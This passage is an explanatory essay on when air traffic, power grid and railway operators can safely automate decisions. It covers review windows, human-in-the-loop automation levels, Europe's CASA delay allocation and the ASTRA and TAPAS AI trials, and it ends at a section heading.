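# Planning Ahead and Acting in Real Time: When to Automate Decisions in Air Traffic, Power Grids and Railways

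## How operational decisions are divided by time, and why that matters for automation

The organisations that run air traffic, electricity grids and railways make some decisions months or days ahead and others in real time. A planner who moves a train in next year's timetable has time to consult colleagues and reconsider, but a dispatcher who moves the same train after a signal failure has only minutes to decide. Each industry has its own names for these stages.

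Software can now propose decisions at every stage, and at some stages it also carries them out. The people responsible for the result have far more time to check its proposals at some stages than at others. People often conclude that automation is easier to justify for decisions made well ahead, because someone can review a proposal before it takes effect. How far this holds depends partly on how much time there is to review each proposal. That can be much shorter than the time before the proposal takes effect, because the action itself takes some of that time and the rest must be divided among all the proposals that need checking.

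### Strategic, pre-tactical and tactical phases

Air traffic has an unusually explicit scheme for dividing decisions by time. The scheme is part of flow management, which matches the number of flights to the capacity of airspace and airports and is separate from keeping individual aircraft apart. Authorities divide airspace into sectors, each handled by one controller or a small team, and a sector can hold only as many aircraft as those people can safely watch. A hotspot is a sector and period in which expected traffic exceeds capacity. Flow managers can respond by splitting the sector between more controllers, sending flights round it, or delaying departures so that fewer aircraft enter it at the same time.

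The *ATFCM Operations Manual* (Pierre, 2025) divides air traffic flow and capacity management (ATFCM) in Europe into three phases. It covers the work of the Network Manager, the part of the intergovernmental organisation EUROCONTROL that coordinates traffic flows across the continent. The strategic phase runs until seven days before the day of operation. Planners use it to find large, foreseeable mismatches between traffic and capacity, such as those caused by air shows, sports events and military exercises, and to agree on measures. In the pre-tactical phase, which takes up the six days before the operation, staff compare expected traffic with expected capacity, adjust the earlier plan and publish a daily plan. In the tactical phase, on the day of operation, they amend the daily plan in real time. The *ATFM Policy Review* (2026) from IFATCA, the international federation of air traffic controllers'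 associations, gives the same division, with the pre-tactical phase running from about a week to one day before.

In electricity, day-ahead scheduling roughly corresponds to the pre-tactical phase and real-time operation to the tactical one. *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (Marot, Rozier and colleagues, 2020), written by staff at the French transmission operator RTE, describes a day-ahead planning service that tells the control room which trends to expect and which actions to consider if a problem occurs. On the day, operators use forecasts in five-minute steps over the next few hours, test possible remedies in a simulator and act.

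The match fails for the fastest decisions. *Thinking fast and slow* (Mathur, 2026), by an engineer at Siemens, lists the timescales of power-system decisions: minutes for dispatch (deciding how much each generator should produce), seconds for the automatic control that keeps the grid's frequency steady, and 16 to 32 milliseconds for a protective relay, a device that opens a circuit breaker when it detects too much current. Engineers make the relay's decision in advance, when they choose its settings, and no person takes part when it acts.

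Railways set the timetable well in advance, and dispatchers adjust traffic during the day. *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, by Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, describes control centres where staff watch traffic around the clock and change a train's speed, path or platform when delays or defects disrupt the schedule. They may have to decide within minutes after an accident or a technical failure, but can have anywhere from minutes to a few hours when the cause is a temporary obstruction or a shift in demand.

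### Two words that change their meaning

"Tactical" covers a whole day for a flow manager but only minutes for a controller. A flow manager who decides at 07:00 to limit the traffic entering a sector at 16:00 is working in the tactical phase, nine hours ahead. A controller acts tactically by telling aircraft already in the air to slow down, hold in a circuit or turn off the planned path for a while. IFATCA calls the controllers' adjustments "flow control" and the wider balancing of demand and capacity "flow management". The objection that tactical automation leaves no time for review may well apply to controllers' decisions but not to flow managers'.

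Mussi and colleagues use the words in yet another way when they discuss splitting and merging sectors. They call a decision pre-tactical if supervisors take it up to one or two hours in advance, and tactical if they take it within minutes. A decision at 13:00 to split a sector at 15:00 is pre-tactical on that scale but tactical on EUROCONTROL's.

The boundary of "strategic" also varies. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) first places strategic flight planning years to months before an operation and pre-tactical work days to hours before it. It later places strategic flow management up to seven days before the day of operation. That could mean planning that ends a week before, which is EUROCONTROL's strategic phase, or planning during the last week, which EUROCONTROL calls pre-tactical. The difference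 matters because a tool that works on tomorrow's traffic has much better information, and much less time, than one that works on next month's.

### The argument from time to review

The ambiguous phrase matters because Leyli-abadi and colleagues use it in their case for early automation. They write that the main limit on airspace capacity is controllers' ability to monitor it on the day, and that it is hard to train and certify new controllers as fast as traffic grows, about 2% a year. Possible responses include giving controllers better tools while they work and distributing flights and controllers beforehand so that fewer sectors overload. Working that early, they say, gives operators "ample time to review automated recommendations".

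That is one sentence in a survey of earlier work, and it doesn't include a measurement of how long a review takes. It also supports only the first step of the argument. Automating decisions made in advance is safer on these grounds only if people have time to examine the proposals, use that time to do so, and catch the bad ones, and if the situation doesn't change much between the approval and the event. If any of these conditions fails, a long interval gives an organisation little protection.

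Decisions made far ahead also tend to have other safeguards behind them, which is a confounding factor. If a flow manager approves a poor plan, the likely results are delay and overworked controllers, but those controllers still keep the aircraft apart. IFATCA insists that responsibility for spacing and separation stays with air traffic control alone. A controller's wrong instruction has far fewer safeguards behind it. A good record for automation in planning could therefore reflect either careful review or the milder consequences of mistakes there. The difference matters when nobody downstream can correct a planning decision, because careful review might still catch a mistake, but the consequences of missing one may no longer be mild.

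### The last time to decide

Mussi and colleagues use lead time, the time between starting an action and its taking effect, to express phases in hours and minutes. The last time to decide is the moment by which the effect must be in place, minus the lead time. In their example, the current in an overloaded power line heats the metal conductor, which expands. If this goes on for long enough, an automatic device disconnects the line, so an operator has to start the remedy early enough for it to work before then.

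The review window is the time between the arrival of a machine's proposal and the last time to decide. With $D$ for the deadline, $L$ for the lead time of the action and $A$ for the moment the proposal arrives:

$$\text{review window} = (D - L) - A$$

Suppose software predicts that a line will overload at 14:00 and the remedy takes 45 minutes, so the operator must decide by 13:15. If the proposal arrives at 12:55, the operator has 20 minutes to review it. If it arrives at 18:00 the day before, the operator has 19 hours 15 minutes, almost sixty times as long. The argument that earlier proposals leave more time for review is most convincing in cases like this.

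The lead time can matter as much as the phase, though. Marot and colleagues point out that switching the connections between lines is quick, whereas starting up generation can take a few hours. If the 12:55 proposal is for a switching operation that takes five minutes, the last time to decide moves to 13:55 and the operator has an hour. If it is for starting a power station that needs three hours, the last time to decide was 11:00, and the proposal comes nearly two hours too late.

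*A Weather Foundation Model for the Power Grid* (2025) applies the same subtraction to crews who protect power lines against ice. A crew helps only if it arrives before the forecast window ends, so the dispatcher's time to decide is the window minus the travel time. With a 24-hour window and a two-hour drive, the dispatcher has 22 hours.

A planning office receives many proposals together, unlike the single proposals considered so far. Suppose the software produces 60 proposals for the next day and two reviewers have four hours each. If they split the proposals between them, they have 8 minutes for each one, less than half the 20 minutes the operator had at 12:55 for a single proposal. If both must review every proposal, each reviewer has 4 minutes per proposal.

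Even 8 minutes is generous, because it assumes that a reviewer can judge each proposal by itself. Marot and colleagues expect grid decisions to become more numerous and more interdependent as operators run the network closer to its limits. Mussi and colleagues note that a local change on a dense railway can affect the whole flow of traffic. To judge one proposal, a reviewer may therefore have to know what happened to the earlier ones.

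Planners who are short of review time can start earlier or bring in more reviewers, which a control room can't do. They can also sort the proposals by how much checking each one needs. If 50 of the 60 are routine and get 3 minutes each, the other 10 get 33 minutes each, which is enough for a serious check. But someone has to identify those 10 before anyone has reviewed them. If the software does the sorting, the reviewers depend on its judgement for that too, and a bad proposal it marks as routine gets only 3 minutes.

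### The price of deciding early

Proposals made earlier rely on earlier forecasts. The software in the example uses a forecast for twenty hours ahead at 18:00 and one for 65 minutes ahead at 12:55. Between those times the wind can drop, a generator can fail and demand can turn out lower than expected. In flow management, Pierre lists staffing problems, significant weather, crises and faults in ground or airborne infrastructure among the reasons for changing the plan on the day. The manual also makes tactical staff responsible for ensuring that measures from the earlier phases are the minimum the situation requires, so planners evidently expect some of what they approved in advance to prove unnecessary.

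The de-icing case allows a more exact statement of the cost. In *A Weather Foundation Model for the Power Grid* the operator either sends a crew or holds it back. If ice forms and no crew has gone, the company bears a loss $L$ (here money, where earlier the letter stood for lead time). A crew that goes out in time avoids a fraction $\alpha$ of that loss. Write $C$ for the cost of sending the crew and $p$ for the forecast probability of ice. The expected saving from sending it is $p\alpha L$, so on average it pays to send the crew when

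$$p > \frac{C}{\alpha L}$$

In an invented example, a crew costs 10,000 euros, the loss from ice would be 100,000 euros, and early action avoids 80% of that loss. The threshold for sending the crew is therefore a 12.5% chance of ice. In the evening the forecast gives a 20% chance, and the manager rightly sends the crew. If the manager had been able to wait until noon, the forecast might have fallen to 5%, and keeping the crew at home would have been right. The reviewer could have studied the proposal all night and still approved it, because the noon forecast did not yet exist.

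A longer review window protects against proposals that are wrong on the available evidence, but it increases the risk that later evidence will make a proposal out of date. Which risk is greater depends on how quickly forecasts improve as the event approaches and how much harm an unnecessary action does. Delaying a holiday flight unnecessarily is a nuisance, while burning fuel at a power station all morning to prevent an overload that never comes may be expensive.

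A plan can also become outdated after a careful review. If staff carry it out anyway, they rely on an approval given for different circumstances. If the software revises it at 12:55, the revision needs its own review, and the time for that is again 20 minutes. The organisation may call the decision pre-tactical because a person approved a plan the day before, even though the version that took effect got no more scrutiny than a tactical decision.

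A partial remedy is to review the options early and choose among them late. Pierre allows flow managers to draw on measures that all parties agreed on in the strategic phase, and the day-ahead planners whom Marot and colleagues describe hand over possible actions along with the forecast. This gives people hours to do the slow work of checking whether a measure is safe and what it would disturb. On the day, they still have to choose correctly, but from a short list that someone has already examined. According to Mussi and colleagues, grid operators also act preventively when they can foresee the problem, when the lead time is critical or when the risk is high, and they keep remedial actions for real time if fast ones are available.

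### From advice to full autonomy

The usefulness of a review window depends on what happens if nobody responds before it closes. Software that only advises or must wait for approval does nothing, while software that acts under supervision carries out its decision. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, treat this as the crucial distinction in the oversight of automated infrastructure. In their terms, a human in the loop must approve an action before the system can proceed, whereas a human on the loop watches a system that acts by itself, and can interrupt it, override it or take back control.

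The European plan for modernising air traffic management, the ATM Master Plan, has a related scale. Its *Automation roadmap*, from the SESAR Joint Undertaking, defines each level by the role left to the human. (SESAR is the European research and development programme for air traffic management.) At level 1 the human is an "enhanced decision-maker", who makes every decision using an overview of feasible options. At level 2 the human is a "director", who evaluates the best solution the automation has calculated, improves it where necessary and has the final say. At level 3 the human is a "supervisor", who decides which tasks or aircraft the automation should handle and can override it. At level 4 the system has full autonomy, but a human "safeguarder" still watches it. The levels correspond roughly to the arrangements as follows.

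| Arrangement | What the machine does | If nobody responds in time | Nearest SESAR level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Shows options; a person decides and acts | Nothing happens | 1 |
| Approval before action (human in the loop) | Proposes a solution and waits | Nothing happens | 2 |
| Supervision with override (human on the loop) | Acts unless a person interrupts | The machine's action goes ahead | 3 |
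| Full autonomy | Acts without routine intervention | The machine's action goes ahead | 4 |

The last row fits least well, because Sharma and Pursiainen use "human out of the loop" for systems that run without routine human involvement, within preset safety limits, whereas level 4 keeps a supervisor. When a level 4 system detects that it may be leaving the conditions it was designed for, it suggests returning to level 3 or lower. That hand-back has its own review window, and the person on duty cannot choose when it opens. The SESAR Joint Undertaking expects European air traffic management to reach level 2 by 2035, and level 4 in certain phases of flight by 2045.

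These levels don't account for how much time the human has to decide. A level 2 tool that proposes tomorrow's sector plan and a level 2 tool that proposes a turn to a controller with ninety seconds to decide give the human the same formal role, but very different chances of performing it.

Doing nothing can also be unsafe. In the worked example, the line overloads at 14:00 if the operator has approved nothing by 13:15. Requiring approval before action protects people from a wrong action only where they can tolerate inaction for as long as the review takes. Sharma and Pursiainen therefore recommend mandatory approval for high-consequence decisions, such as reconfiguring a network or restoring service after a failure, and full automation where people are physically too slow, as when a grid has milliseconds to stop a cascade of failures.

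Engineers routinely accept the grid relay that acts in 16 to 32 milliseconds, although nobody has time to review its decisions, because it performs a narrow function, its designers can test it before installation, and waiting for a person would defeat its purpose. More time for review therefore doesn't always make automation easier to justify. Sharma and Pursiainen likewise say that the design and safeguards of fast automation must assure functional safety. Their recommendations draw on standards, law and research on crises, and no trial compared the four modes, so the recommendations are more useful for explaining the reasons for each mode than as evidence that it works. Neither the argument from review time nor the reasons for accepting the relay apply well to decisions where a person has some seconds or minutes and the task is too varied to test exhaustively in advance.

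### Automation bias and calibrated trust

The arithmetic shows how much time a reviewer has, but not how the reviewer uses it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking, or to assume nothing is wrong because the machine hasn't flagged a problem. A planner may carefully examine all 60 proposals and never look for a hotspot that the software failed to detect, because no proposal mentions it. Psychologists have run experiments on whether people check machine advice better when they have more time.

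Mussi and colleagues describe the wider problem as a mismatch between trust and capability. Overtrust means relying on a system more than its reliability justifies. In their hypothetical example, an operator in a grid emergency relies on the software's recommendations, fails to intervene manually on a congested line and so lets failures spread. Undertrust is the opposite error, in which operators miss the benefit the tool could have brought. Marot and colleagues add that operators who come to rely on persuasive recommendations may gradually lose their detailed knowledge of their own part of the grid, which they would need most when the system fails. Early planning offers no obvious protection against this. A planner who has approved good proposals for two years may be less able to recognise a bad one than a newcomer who still works everything out by hand.

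Calibrated trust is reliance on a tool that matches how reliable the tool is in the situation at hand. For example, software's proposals might be right 95% of the time on ordinary days and 60% of the time in storms. A reviewer who accepts 90% of proposals in all weather would look sensible on a yearly average, but would reject some good proposals on ordinary days and accept many bad ones in storms.

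## Europe's flow management: planning the day and allocating delays automatically

European flow managers spend almost a week planning each day's traffic, and they consult control centres and airlines before the plan takes effect. But when a sector is too busy, software decides how long each flight waits on the ground, and nobody approves the individual delays beforehand. Pierre describes this arrangement, which airlines and controllers accept even though the unreviewed decisions are the most numerous.

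### From last week's traffic to tomorrow's plan

The first traffic forecast for a Thursday in winter is a copy of an earlier day, usually the previous Thursday or the one before. A system called PREDICT loads the archived flights and adds those that airlines intend to fly, based on the take-off and landing times they hold at busy airports. In the last three days before that Thursday, it also uses a forecast of North Atlantic traffic from NATS, the British air navigation company. The Network Manager's pre-tactical team chooses a different reference day if a strike disrupted the usual one or if the Thursday falls at Christmas. Staff can also correct the forecast by hand, although the next automatic update may overwrite their correction.

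Area control centres, which handle the traffic between airports, supply the capacity figures. Each has access to a flow management position, a desk whose staff match traffic to the controllers available. These local flow managers enter which sectors will be open, when, and how many flights each can accept. This last figure is called the monitoring value. If more flights than this are due to enter a sector in any rolling hour, staff consider taking action. A function called OPTICON helps them choose between sector layouts. If they leave the entries out of date, they take full responsibility for any overload that follows.

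Suppose a sector has a monitoring value of 30, and PREDICT shows 38 entries between 10:00 and 11:00 on Thursday. The local flow managers can split the sector, reroute flights, or accept a few more than 30 if some of the flights need little work. If they find no better alternative, they use a regulation, which holds flights on the ground. The Network Manager's staff can test these measures in a simulator called SIMEX before applying them to live traffic.

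Thursday's plan exists as a draft on Tuesday. By 12:30 UTC on Wednesday, the pre-tactical team updates it with the centres' requests and its own proposals. The centres have until 13:30 to respond, and the team treats no response as agreement. At 17:00 the team transfers the plan to the system that manages live traffic, then publishes a summary for airlines and airports. In summer each step comes an hour earlier.

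The six-day planning process leaves about an hour for comments on the nearly final plan. Centres can see the draft earlier, and the team keeps talking to those for which the plan has changed significantly. Even so, if a centre has not commented by 13:30, its flow manager may have checked the plan and found nothing wrong, or nobody there may have looked at it.

### Who decides and who can refuse

| Role | Main decisions | What it can refuse |
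|---|---|---|
| Local flow managers | Sector openings; whether to regulate their own sectors | A regulation of their own sectors; extra traffic from a rerouting plan |
| Network Manager | Measures that affect several centres; technical settings of a regulation | Faulty requests; delays that would overload a neighbouring sector; slot swaps |
| Airlines | Which flights to operate, and on which filed routes | Some offers of a new route or an earlier slot, but not the regulation |

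The consultation is meant to reach consensus. If the Network Manager's staff think a regulation would harm the wider network but can't persuade the local flow managers, the local request goes ahead, and staff may record the disagreement for later analysis. This leaves the final decision to the local flow managers, whose controllers would face the overload. It also lets one centre impose delays on airlines over the Network Manager's objection.

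Rerouting works differently because it moves traffic into another centre's sectors. The Network Manager coordinates it, often using a scenario, which is a set of reroutings that staff prepared earlier. A centre can block the scenario on the day of operation by refusing the extra traffic.

Airlines join the daily conferences but have no veto. Failing to reply can also have worse consequences for an airline than for a control centre. When a scenario would delay a flight by more than 20 minutes, the system suspends the flight and offers a provisional take-off time, which the airline has 20 minutes to confirm. If the airline doesn't reply, it loses the offer and the flight remains suspended.

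On Thursday the Network Manager's tactical team runs the plan, and local flow managers decide whether to change or cancel their own regulations. Cancelling a regulation can release flights together and overload another centre, so the tactical team simulates the effect on the sectors further along before lifting a very restrictive one.

### How CASA allocates delay

Once staff have agreed on the sector, the period and the hourly rate, the Network Manager activates the regulation. The Computer Assisted Slot Allocation system (CASA) then builds a list of slots, each a time for one flight to enter the sector. At $r$ entries an hour, the slots are $60/r$ minutes apart. Filing a flight plan counts as requesting a slot, so airlines don't apply separately.

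CASA orders the flights by their expected time of entry into the sector and gives each one a provisional slot. In simplified form, each flight takes the first free slot at or after its expected time. At 30 entries an hour, the slots are two minutes apart, so five flights that would have arrived within three minutes of each other spread over eight minutes.

| Flight | Expected entry | Slot | Delay |
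|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10:00 | 10:00 | 0 min |
| B | 10:01 | 10:02 | 1 min |
| C | 10:01 | 10:04 | 3 min |
| D | 10:02 | 10:06 | 4 min |
| E | 10:03 | 10:08 | 5 min |
| Total | | | 13 min |

CASA calculates a flight's take-off time by subtracting the flying time to the sector from the slot time. Suppose flight E needs 10 minutes to taxi and 50 minutes to fly to the sector. It was due to leave its stand at 09:03 and take off at 09:13, so a five-minute delay moves its take-off to 09:18. The system sends that time to the airline and the control tower at 07:03, two hours before the planned departure from the stand.

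Until that message goes out, each new flight plan can change the provisional slot. After that, other flights can't normally take the slot, but CASA checks every minute whether it can offer an earlier one. If flight B cancels early enough, C can move up to 10:02, D to 10:04 and E to 10:06, and the total delay falls from 13 minutes to 6.

The real system is more complicated. When two flights need the same slot, a priority factor can put one ahead of the other. At 30 to 49 entries an hour, CASA also initially reserves two slots an hour for flights whose plans change after they have received a take-off time. At these rates, it also applies a six-minute window that affects how it spreads small delays.

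### Reviewing the rule instead of each delay

People decide whether to regulate traffic, and where, when and at what rate. CASA then automatically assigns delays to individual flights. In terms of automation levels, regulations require human approval before action, while individual delays are automated with human supervision and override. Staff watch the slot list, try to resolve long delays, and can give a flight a different slot by hand.

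Having a person approve every delay before it takes effect would be impractical. Pierre gives the example of a four-hour regulation at 28 entries an hour, which has 112 slots. A single reviewer spending 8 minutes on each would need almost 15 hours, during which CASA would have searched for improvements hundreds of times.

It would also achieve little for the total delay. If $e_i$ is the expected entry time of flight $i$ and $s_i$ is its slot, then

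$$\text{total delay} = \sum_i (s_i - e_i) = \sum_i s_i - \sum_i e_i$$

If the same flights fill the same slots and none enters before its expected time, their order doesn't change the total delay. For example, a reviewer could give flight E the 10:04 slot and move C and D back to 10:06 and 10:08. Flight E would then wait 1 minute instead of 5, but the five flights would still wait 13 minutes in total.

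The hourly rate affects the total delay much more. At 20 entries an hour, the slots would be at 10:00, 10:03, 10:06, 10:09 and 10:12, and the total delay would be 23 minutes. A flow manager therefore prevents more unnecessary delay by checking the rate carefully than by rearranging the queue.

Most of the safety risk also comes from how the rate is set. A rate that is too low makes flights wait unnecessarily, while one that is too high may send controllers more traffic than they can safely handle, which the regulation is meant to prevent. An odd choice by CASA about which flight waits usually adds some minutes of delay, and controllers still keep the aircraft apart.

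Airlines also know roughly what to expect, because the rule starts from first come, first served. The rule isn't completely transparent, because the manual's annex on slot allocation gives CASA's aim, to minimise total delay, but doesn't explain how the system calculates the priority factor. Even so, flow managers are used to CASA, and those in the TAPAS simulations of AI planning tools said they trusted it.

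An airline can ask the Network Manager's helpdesk for a better slot. EUROCONTROL appears to help in cases such as special medical flights, flights that a delay would push into a night curfew, and flights with severe delays from weather measures. Airlines can also swap slots between flights under the same regulation. According to guidance from EUROCONTROL (2022), a flight can take part in up to three swaps, and the Network Manager's staff may refuse a swap. Swaps are useful because the delay total counts every minute equally, even though a five-minute delay may be trivial for one flight and make another's passengers miss their connections.

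The deadline for a swap is the take-off time minus the taxi time, a margin that depends on the airport, and a further 3 minutes. With a margin of 5 minutes, flight E's airline has until 09:00, nearly two hours after it learned of the delay. The person with time to review the decision therefore works at the airline, and can start only after the system has acted.

Appeals can also become too numerous for individual review. In an instruction for a February 2025 software release, EUROCONTROL describes rules for rejecting helpdesk requests for a better slot, apparently when the delay is below a set minimum. If so, a person may never see an appeal against a small delay.

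For short peaks, people do choose the flights. In a "cherry pick" regulation, the local flow manager selects the few flights that make the traffic complicated and delays each by no more than 20 minutes. The Network Manager's staff then check whether other sectors can take those flights at their new times, and refuse the request if not. This works for a handful of flights in a peak of an hour or so, but would be hard to do for 112 flights.

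### Unfair delay, unnecessary delay and the weather

The shared rule doesn't spread delay equally across flights. A regulation can't delay a flight that was already in the air when staff created it, or one departing from outside the area where the Network Manager can apply its measures. If a sector receives ten flights from North America in an hour, its controllers have to handle all of them, and flights waiting at European airports absorb the resulting delay, even if the transatlantic flights contributed just as much to the congestion.

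Reviewing regulations one at a time can also miss how they interact. A flight under two regulations takes the longer of its two delays, and CASA forces it into the other sector's list at the resulting time, where it may bunch with other flights. Pierre describes a morning departure regulation at German airports that pushes flights together into an afternoon arrival regulation at Tenerife South. Staff can link the two so that the slots satisfy both, and the software flags strong influences, but Pierre concedes that connections between distant regulations aren't easy to spot.

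Some regulations may also turn out to be unnecessary. A local flow manager can request one the day before as a precaution, even if it doesn't resolve a predicted overload. The Network Manager accepts these precautionary requests only for the period between midnight and 09:00, and the local centre has to reassess them on the day. But a flight due to leave its stand at 06:00 receives its take-off time at 04:00, so its crew and passengers may already have changed their plans by the time somebody cancels the regulation.

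Weather makes it even harder to settle a plan early. The Network Manager publishes its assessment of Thursday's weather at 14:00 on Wednesday, half an hour after the winter deadline for objections to the plan. It updates the assessment at 19:00, two hours after the plan moves to the live system. Planners do have some information before then, because the Network Manager's staff brief them throughout the day and the centres watch their own forecasts.

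Planners may reroute traffic based on an early weather forecast. EUROCONTROL's *Network Capacity and Weather based operations 2025* (2025) sets the thresholds. If the imbalance between demand and capacity is at least 15% in an area forecast to be high-risk, or at least 20% regardless of risk, the pre-tactical team applies rerouting scenarios and simulates where the traffic would go. If the storms then form elsewhere, the flights may have taken a longer route for no benefit, and they may have been moved into the sectors that need relief.

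When fog lifts early, staff can raise the rate or cancel the regulation. CASA can then give earlier slots to flights still waiting, but it can't undo delay they have already had. An unexpected storm is harder to handle, because a regulation can delay only flights that are still on the ground. If staff create one at 09:00 for a sector that will be too busy at 10:00, any flight that needs more than an hour in the air to get there has already taken off. In the last hour before an overload, flow managers need measures that also work on aircraft in flight.

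### What AI adds: the ASTRA project

Much of the recent work on the operational system concerns its user interfaces. The main products in EUROCONTROL's *iNM Wave 2.3 Release Notes* (2026) are new interfaces for flow managers and control towers, available from 22 April 2026. ASTRA, a research project in Europe's SESAR programme, uses AI more ambitiously. Like the American SMART platform, it aims to recommend action before congestion forms, in ASTRA's case up to an hour ahead.

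ASTRA looks for complex traffic situations, which an hourly count of flights can miss. Twenty aircraft that climb, descend and cross each other's paths may be harder for a controller to manage than thirty flying steadily in the same direction. According to *AI-Enabled Tactical FMP Hotspot Prediction and Resolution (ASTRA)* (2025), advanced tools at some control centres can identify such situations about 20 minutes beforehand. Controllers therefore often have to resolve them with last-minute instructions.

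The proposed system predicts the path of each aircraft and finds where the traffic will become complicated. A second component then suggests ways to simplify it, such as a new route or altitude for one flight. This component uses reinforcement learning, meaning that it learns by trial and error which actions earn a high score for reducing complexity. The local flow manager would see the suggestions ranked by how much they reduce complexity and how likely they are to work, along with a map of the traffic with and without each change.

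The extra warning could make the review window much longer. Suppose traffic will become too complex at 15:00 and a route change takes 20 minutes to coordinate and carry out, so the flow manager must decide by 14:40. A warning 20 minutes ahead would leave no time for review, whereas one from ASTRA at 14:00 would leave 40 minutes. The prediction has to be right, however, and one expert the project consulted pointed out that complexity often comes from unexpected traffic, such as aircraft that deviate from their flight plans.

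The evidence published in 2025 mostly concerns ASTRA's concept rather than the tool itself. A board of four experts gave opinions on the concept and the list of requirements, either in a workshop or in writing. They generally endorsed the concept, but their review produced no figures on how often ASTRA predicts correctly or whether its suggestions help. The project began at the lowest of nine technology readiness levels, and the project team expected to reach the second by early 2026. The plan included a real-time simulation to compare work with and without the tool, but no date for operational use.

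The experts worried about a "domino effect", in which solving one problem could create another in the same or a neighbouring sector. The designers intend to prevent this by tuning the algorithms. The experts also expected more coordination between flow managers and controllers. They thought explanations of the suggestions would increase trust, though one doubted that the technology for explaining AI decisions was advanced enough to make them understandable.

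Flow managers have less need for such explanations with CASA because its rule is simple. They can work out beforehand what it will do to five flights at 30 entries an hour. The proposals of a system trained by reinforcement learning are much harder to predict in traffic it wasn't trained on, so the flow manager has to judge each one as it comes.

Some of the changes the experts hoped ASTRA would bring could also weaken the protection that makes planning errors tolerable. The experts suggested that control centres could roster controllers more efficiently once they trusted the tool to resolve typical cases. If that means fewer controllers on duty, a smaller team would have to handle the traffic and keep the aircraft apart after a missed prediction.

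## The TAPAS simulations: AI tested a day ahead and ten minutes ahead

In TAPAS, an earlier SESAR project that ended in 2022, Spanish operational staff tried two working prototypes in simulations, whereas ASTRA's experts judged a concept. One prototype planned delays for the next day's traffic. The other advised controllers about aircraft that would come too close together within ten minutes. Valle, Lema and colleagues report the staff's reactions in *Transparency & Explainability in higher levels of automation in the ATM domain*.

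The results only partly support the argument that automation is more acceptable when people have time to review its decisions. Flow managers were willing to let the day-ahead software carry out its plan without their approval, while controllers were divided about allowing this for the ten-minute software. But the flow managers' willingness didn't depend on careful review, since they said they would seldom read the detailed explanations, even with a day's notice.

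### How the day-ahead prototype assigns delays

Flow managers usually work on one overloaded sector at a time, but the day-ahead prototype treats the whole of Spanish airspace over 24 hours as a single problem. *Explaining deep reinforcement learning decisions in complex multiagent settings* (Kravaris, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) describes the method. Each flight has a software agent that decides for it, and a busy day has more than 6,500 flights. The simulation moves forward in 10-minute steps, and at each step every agent adds 0 to 10 minutes of ground delay, until the flight reaches a set maximum. The software can also cap a flight's altitude. It counts a hotspot wherever traffic exceeds 110% of a sector's capacity, so a sector that can take 30 flights an hour becomes a hotspot above 33.

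The agents learn by reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method that ASTRA also uses. A neural network estimates the total future reward from each possible delay, and the agent chooses the delay with the highest estimate. A reward one step later counts 99% as much as an immediate one, and a reward 100 minutes later still counts about 90% as much. Training can therefore discourage a delay that clears one hotspot but causes another later in the morning.

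Kravaris and colleagues report results for three days in July 2019, alongside those of the real regulations on the same days. The prototype's hotspot counts are averages, so they include fractions.

| Day | Hotspots at the start | Left after the real regulations | Left by the prototype | Average delay per flight, real | Average delay per flight, prototype |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 July | 100 | 99 | 38.4 | 3.3 min | 13.0 min |
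| 8 July | 79 | 81 | 4.6 | 2.9 min | 11.4 min |
| 14 July | 92 | 74 | 4.8 | 2.7 min | 10.7 min |

The prototype cleared far more hotspots, but it imposed about four times as much delay. Kravaris and colleagues warn that the two sets of results aren't directly comparable, because real planners leave many hotspots until the day of the flights, when they have other remedies such as changing the sectors. The prototype may therefore have imposed some of its extra delay to clear hotspots that staff could have resolved with less delay a few hours before they arose.

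The software also did worse on days it hadn't been trained on. A version trained on five other days left 23.7 of the 92 hotspots on 14 July. After 500 more rounds of training on that day's traffic, it left 5. A day's notice could allow time for this extra training, but it would have to use a forecast. If the traffic changed overnight, part of the training would no longer match the actual traffic.

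To explain the network's choices, the researchers trained a decision tree, a series of simple tests, to imitate them. For one flight at one step, the tree supplies arguments for the chosen delay and counterarguments for the alternatives. Depending on the day, it matched the network's choice of delay about 90% to 97% of the time. When the two differ, the flow manager reads reasons for a delay that the network didn't choose.

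These explanations can also be very long. A tree trained on a single day could apply up to 28 tests in a row. On 5 July, the prototype delayed more than 1,500 flights, by 56 minutes on average. A delay of that length takes at least six steps to build up, so a full explanation of one could run to 168 tests.

### The flow managers' trial

Staff from ENAIRE, the Spanish air navigation company, tried the day-ahead prototype for three days, using traffic through the Madrid control centre's airspace on some of the busiest days of 2019. Valle and colleagues say the first day was for training, whereas Kravaris and colleagues say staff had two days to get used to the tools. The team ran eight exercises and collected opinions through questionnaires, debriefings and over-the-shoulder observation. Neither paper gives the number of participants, though Kravaris and colleagues say it limited them to a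 qualitative analysis.

The exercises covered the first three SESAR automation levels. At level 1, the staff resolved hotspots by hand. At level 2, they could test the software's proposals in a simulator before deciding whether to apply them. At level 3, the software sent its measures to the simulated network automatically, and the staff used traffic charts afterwards to understand what had happened.

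The manual exercises were harder than a flow manager's real job because they left out CASA, so participants had to calculate the delays themselves. They dealt efficiently with small overloads but found it very difficult to resolve every overload, even within the Madrid area. This made the manual results a weak baseline for the AI, and the trial can't show how much the AI would add to the tools flow managers already use.

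At level 2 the software helped with more complex hotspots, but staff couldn't easily accept one part of a solution and reject another. Valle and colleagues write that staff had to implement all of a solution or none of it, whereas Kravaris and colleagues write that they could select some of the measures, but that the subset didn't always work. In both accounts, the difficulty arose because measures depended on each other.

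In an invented example, a sector can take 30 flights an hour, and the software counts more than 33 as a hotspot. The forecast has 36 flights entering between 10:00 and 11:00, 32 in the next hour and 25 in the hour after that. The software delays five flights from the first hour into the second, leaving 31 in the first but 37 in the second. It then delays five other flights from the second hour into the third, leaving 32 and 30. A flow manager who checks the delays one by one would find no reason for the last five, because none of those flights was in a hotspot on the original forecast. If the manager rejects them, the overload moves to the hour starting at 11:00.

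More review time would help only partly. If staff can accept or reject each of ten measures separately, there are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible combinations. Simulating them all at two minutes each would take about 34 hours, and a real plan has many more than ten measures.

The participants asked for a more practical process in which they would select measures for some of the flights, look at the result and then have the software work on the remaining problems. A day's notice would give staff and software time to go through several rounds before the plan took effect.

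Each control centre also has the right to refuse a regulation of its own sectors. If a national solution works only as a whole, one centre's refusal could undo the benefit for the others. The flow managers wanted a guarantee that the software would follow fair rules and favour no airline or country, but they didn't reject the national approach.

### Why flow managers accepted level 3

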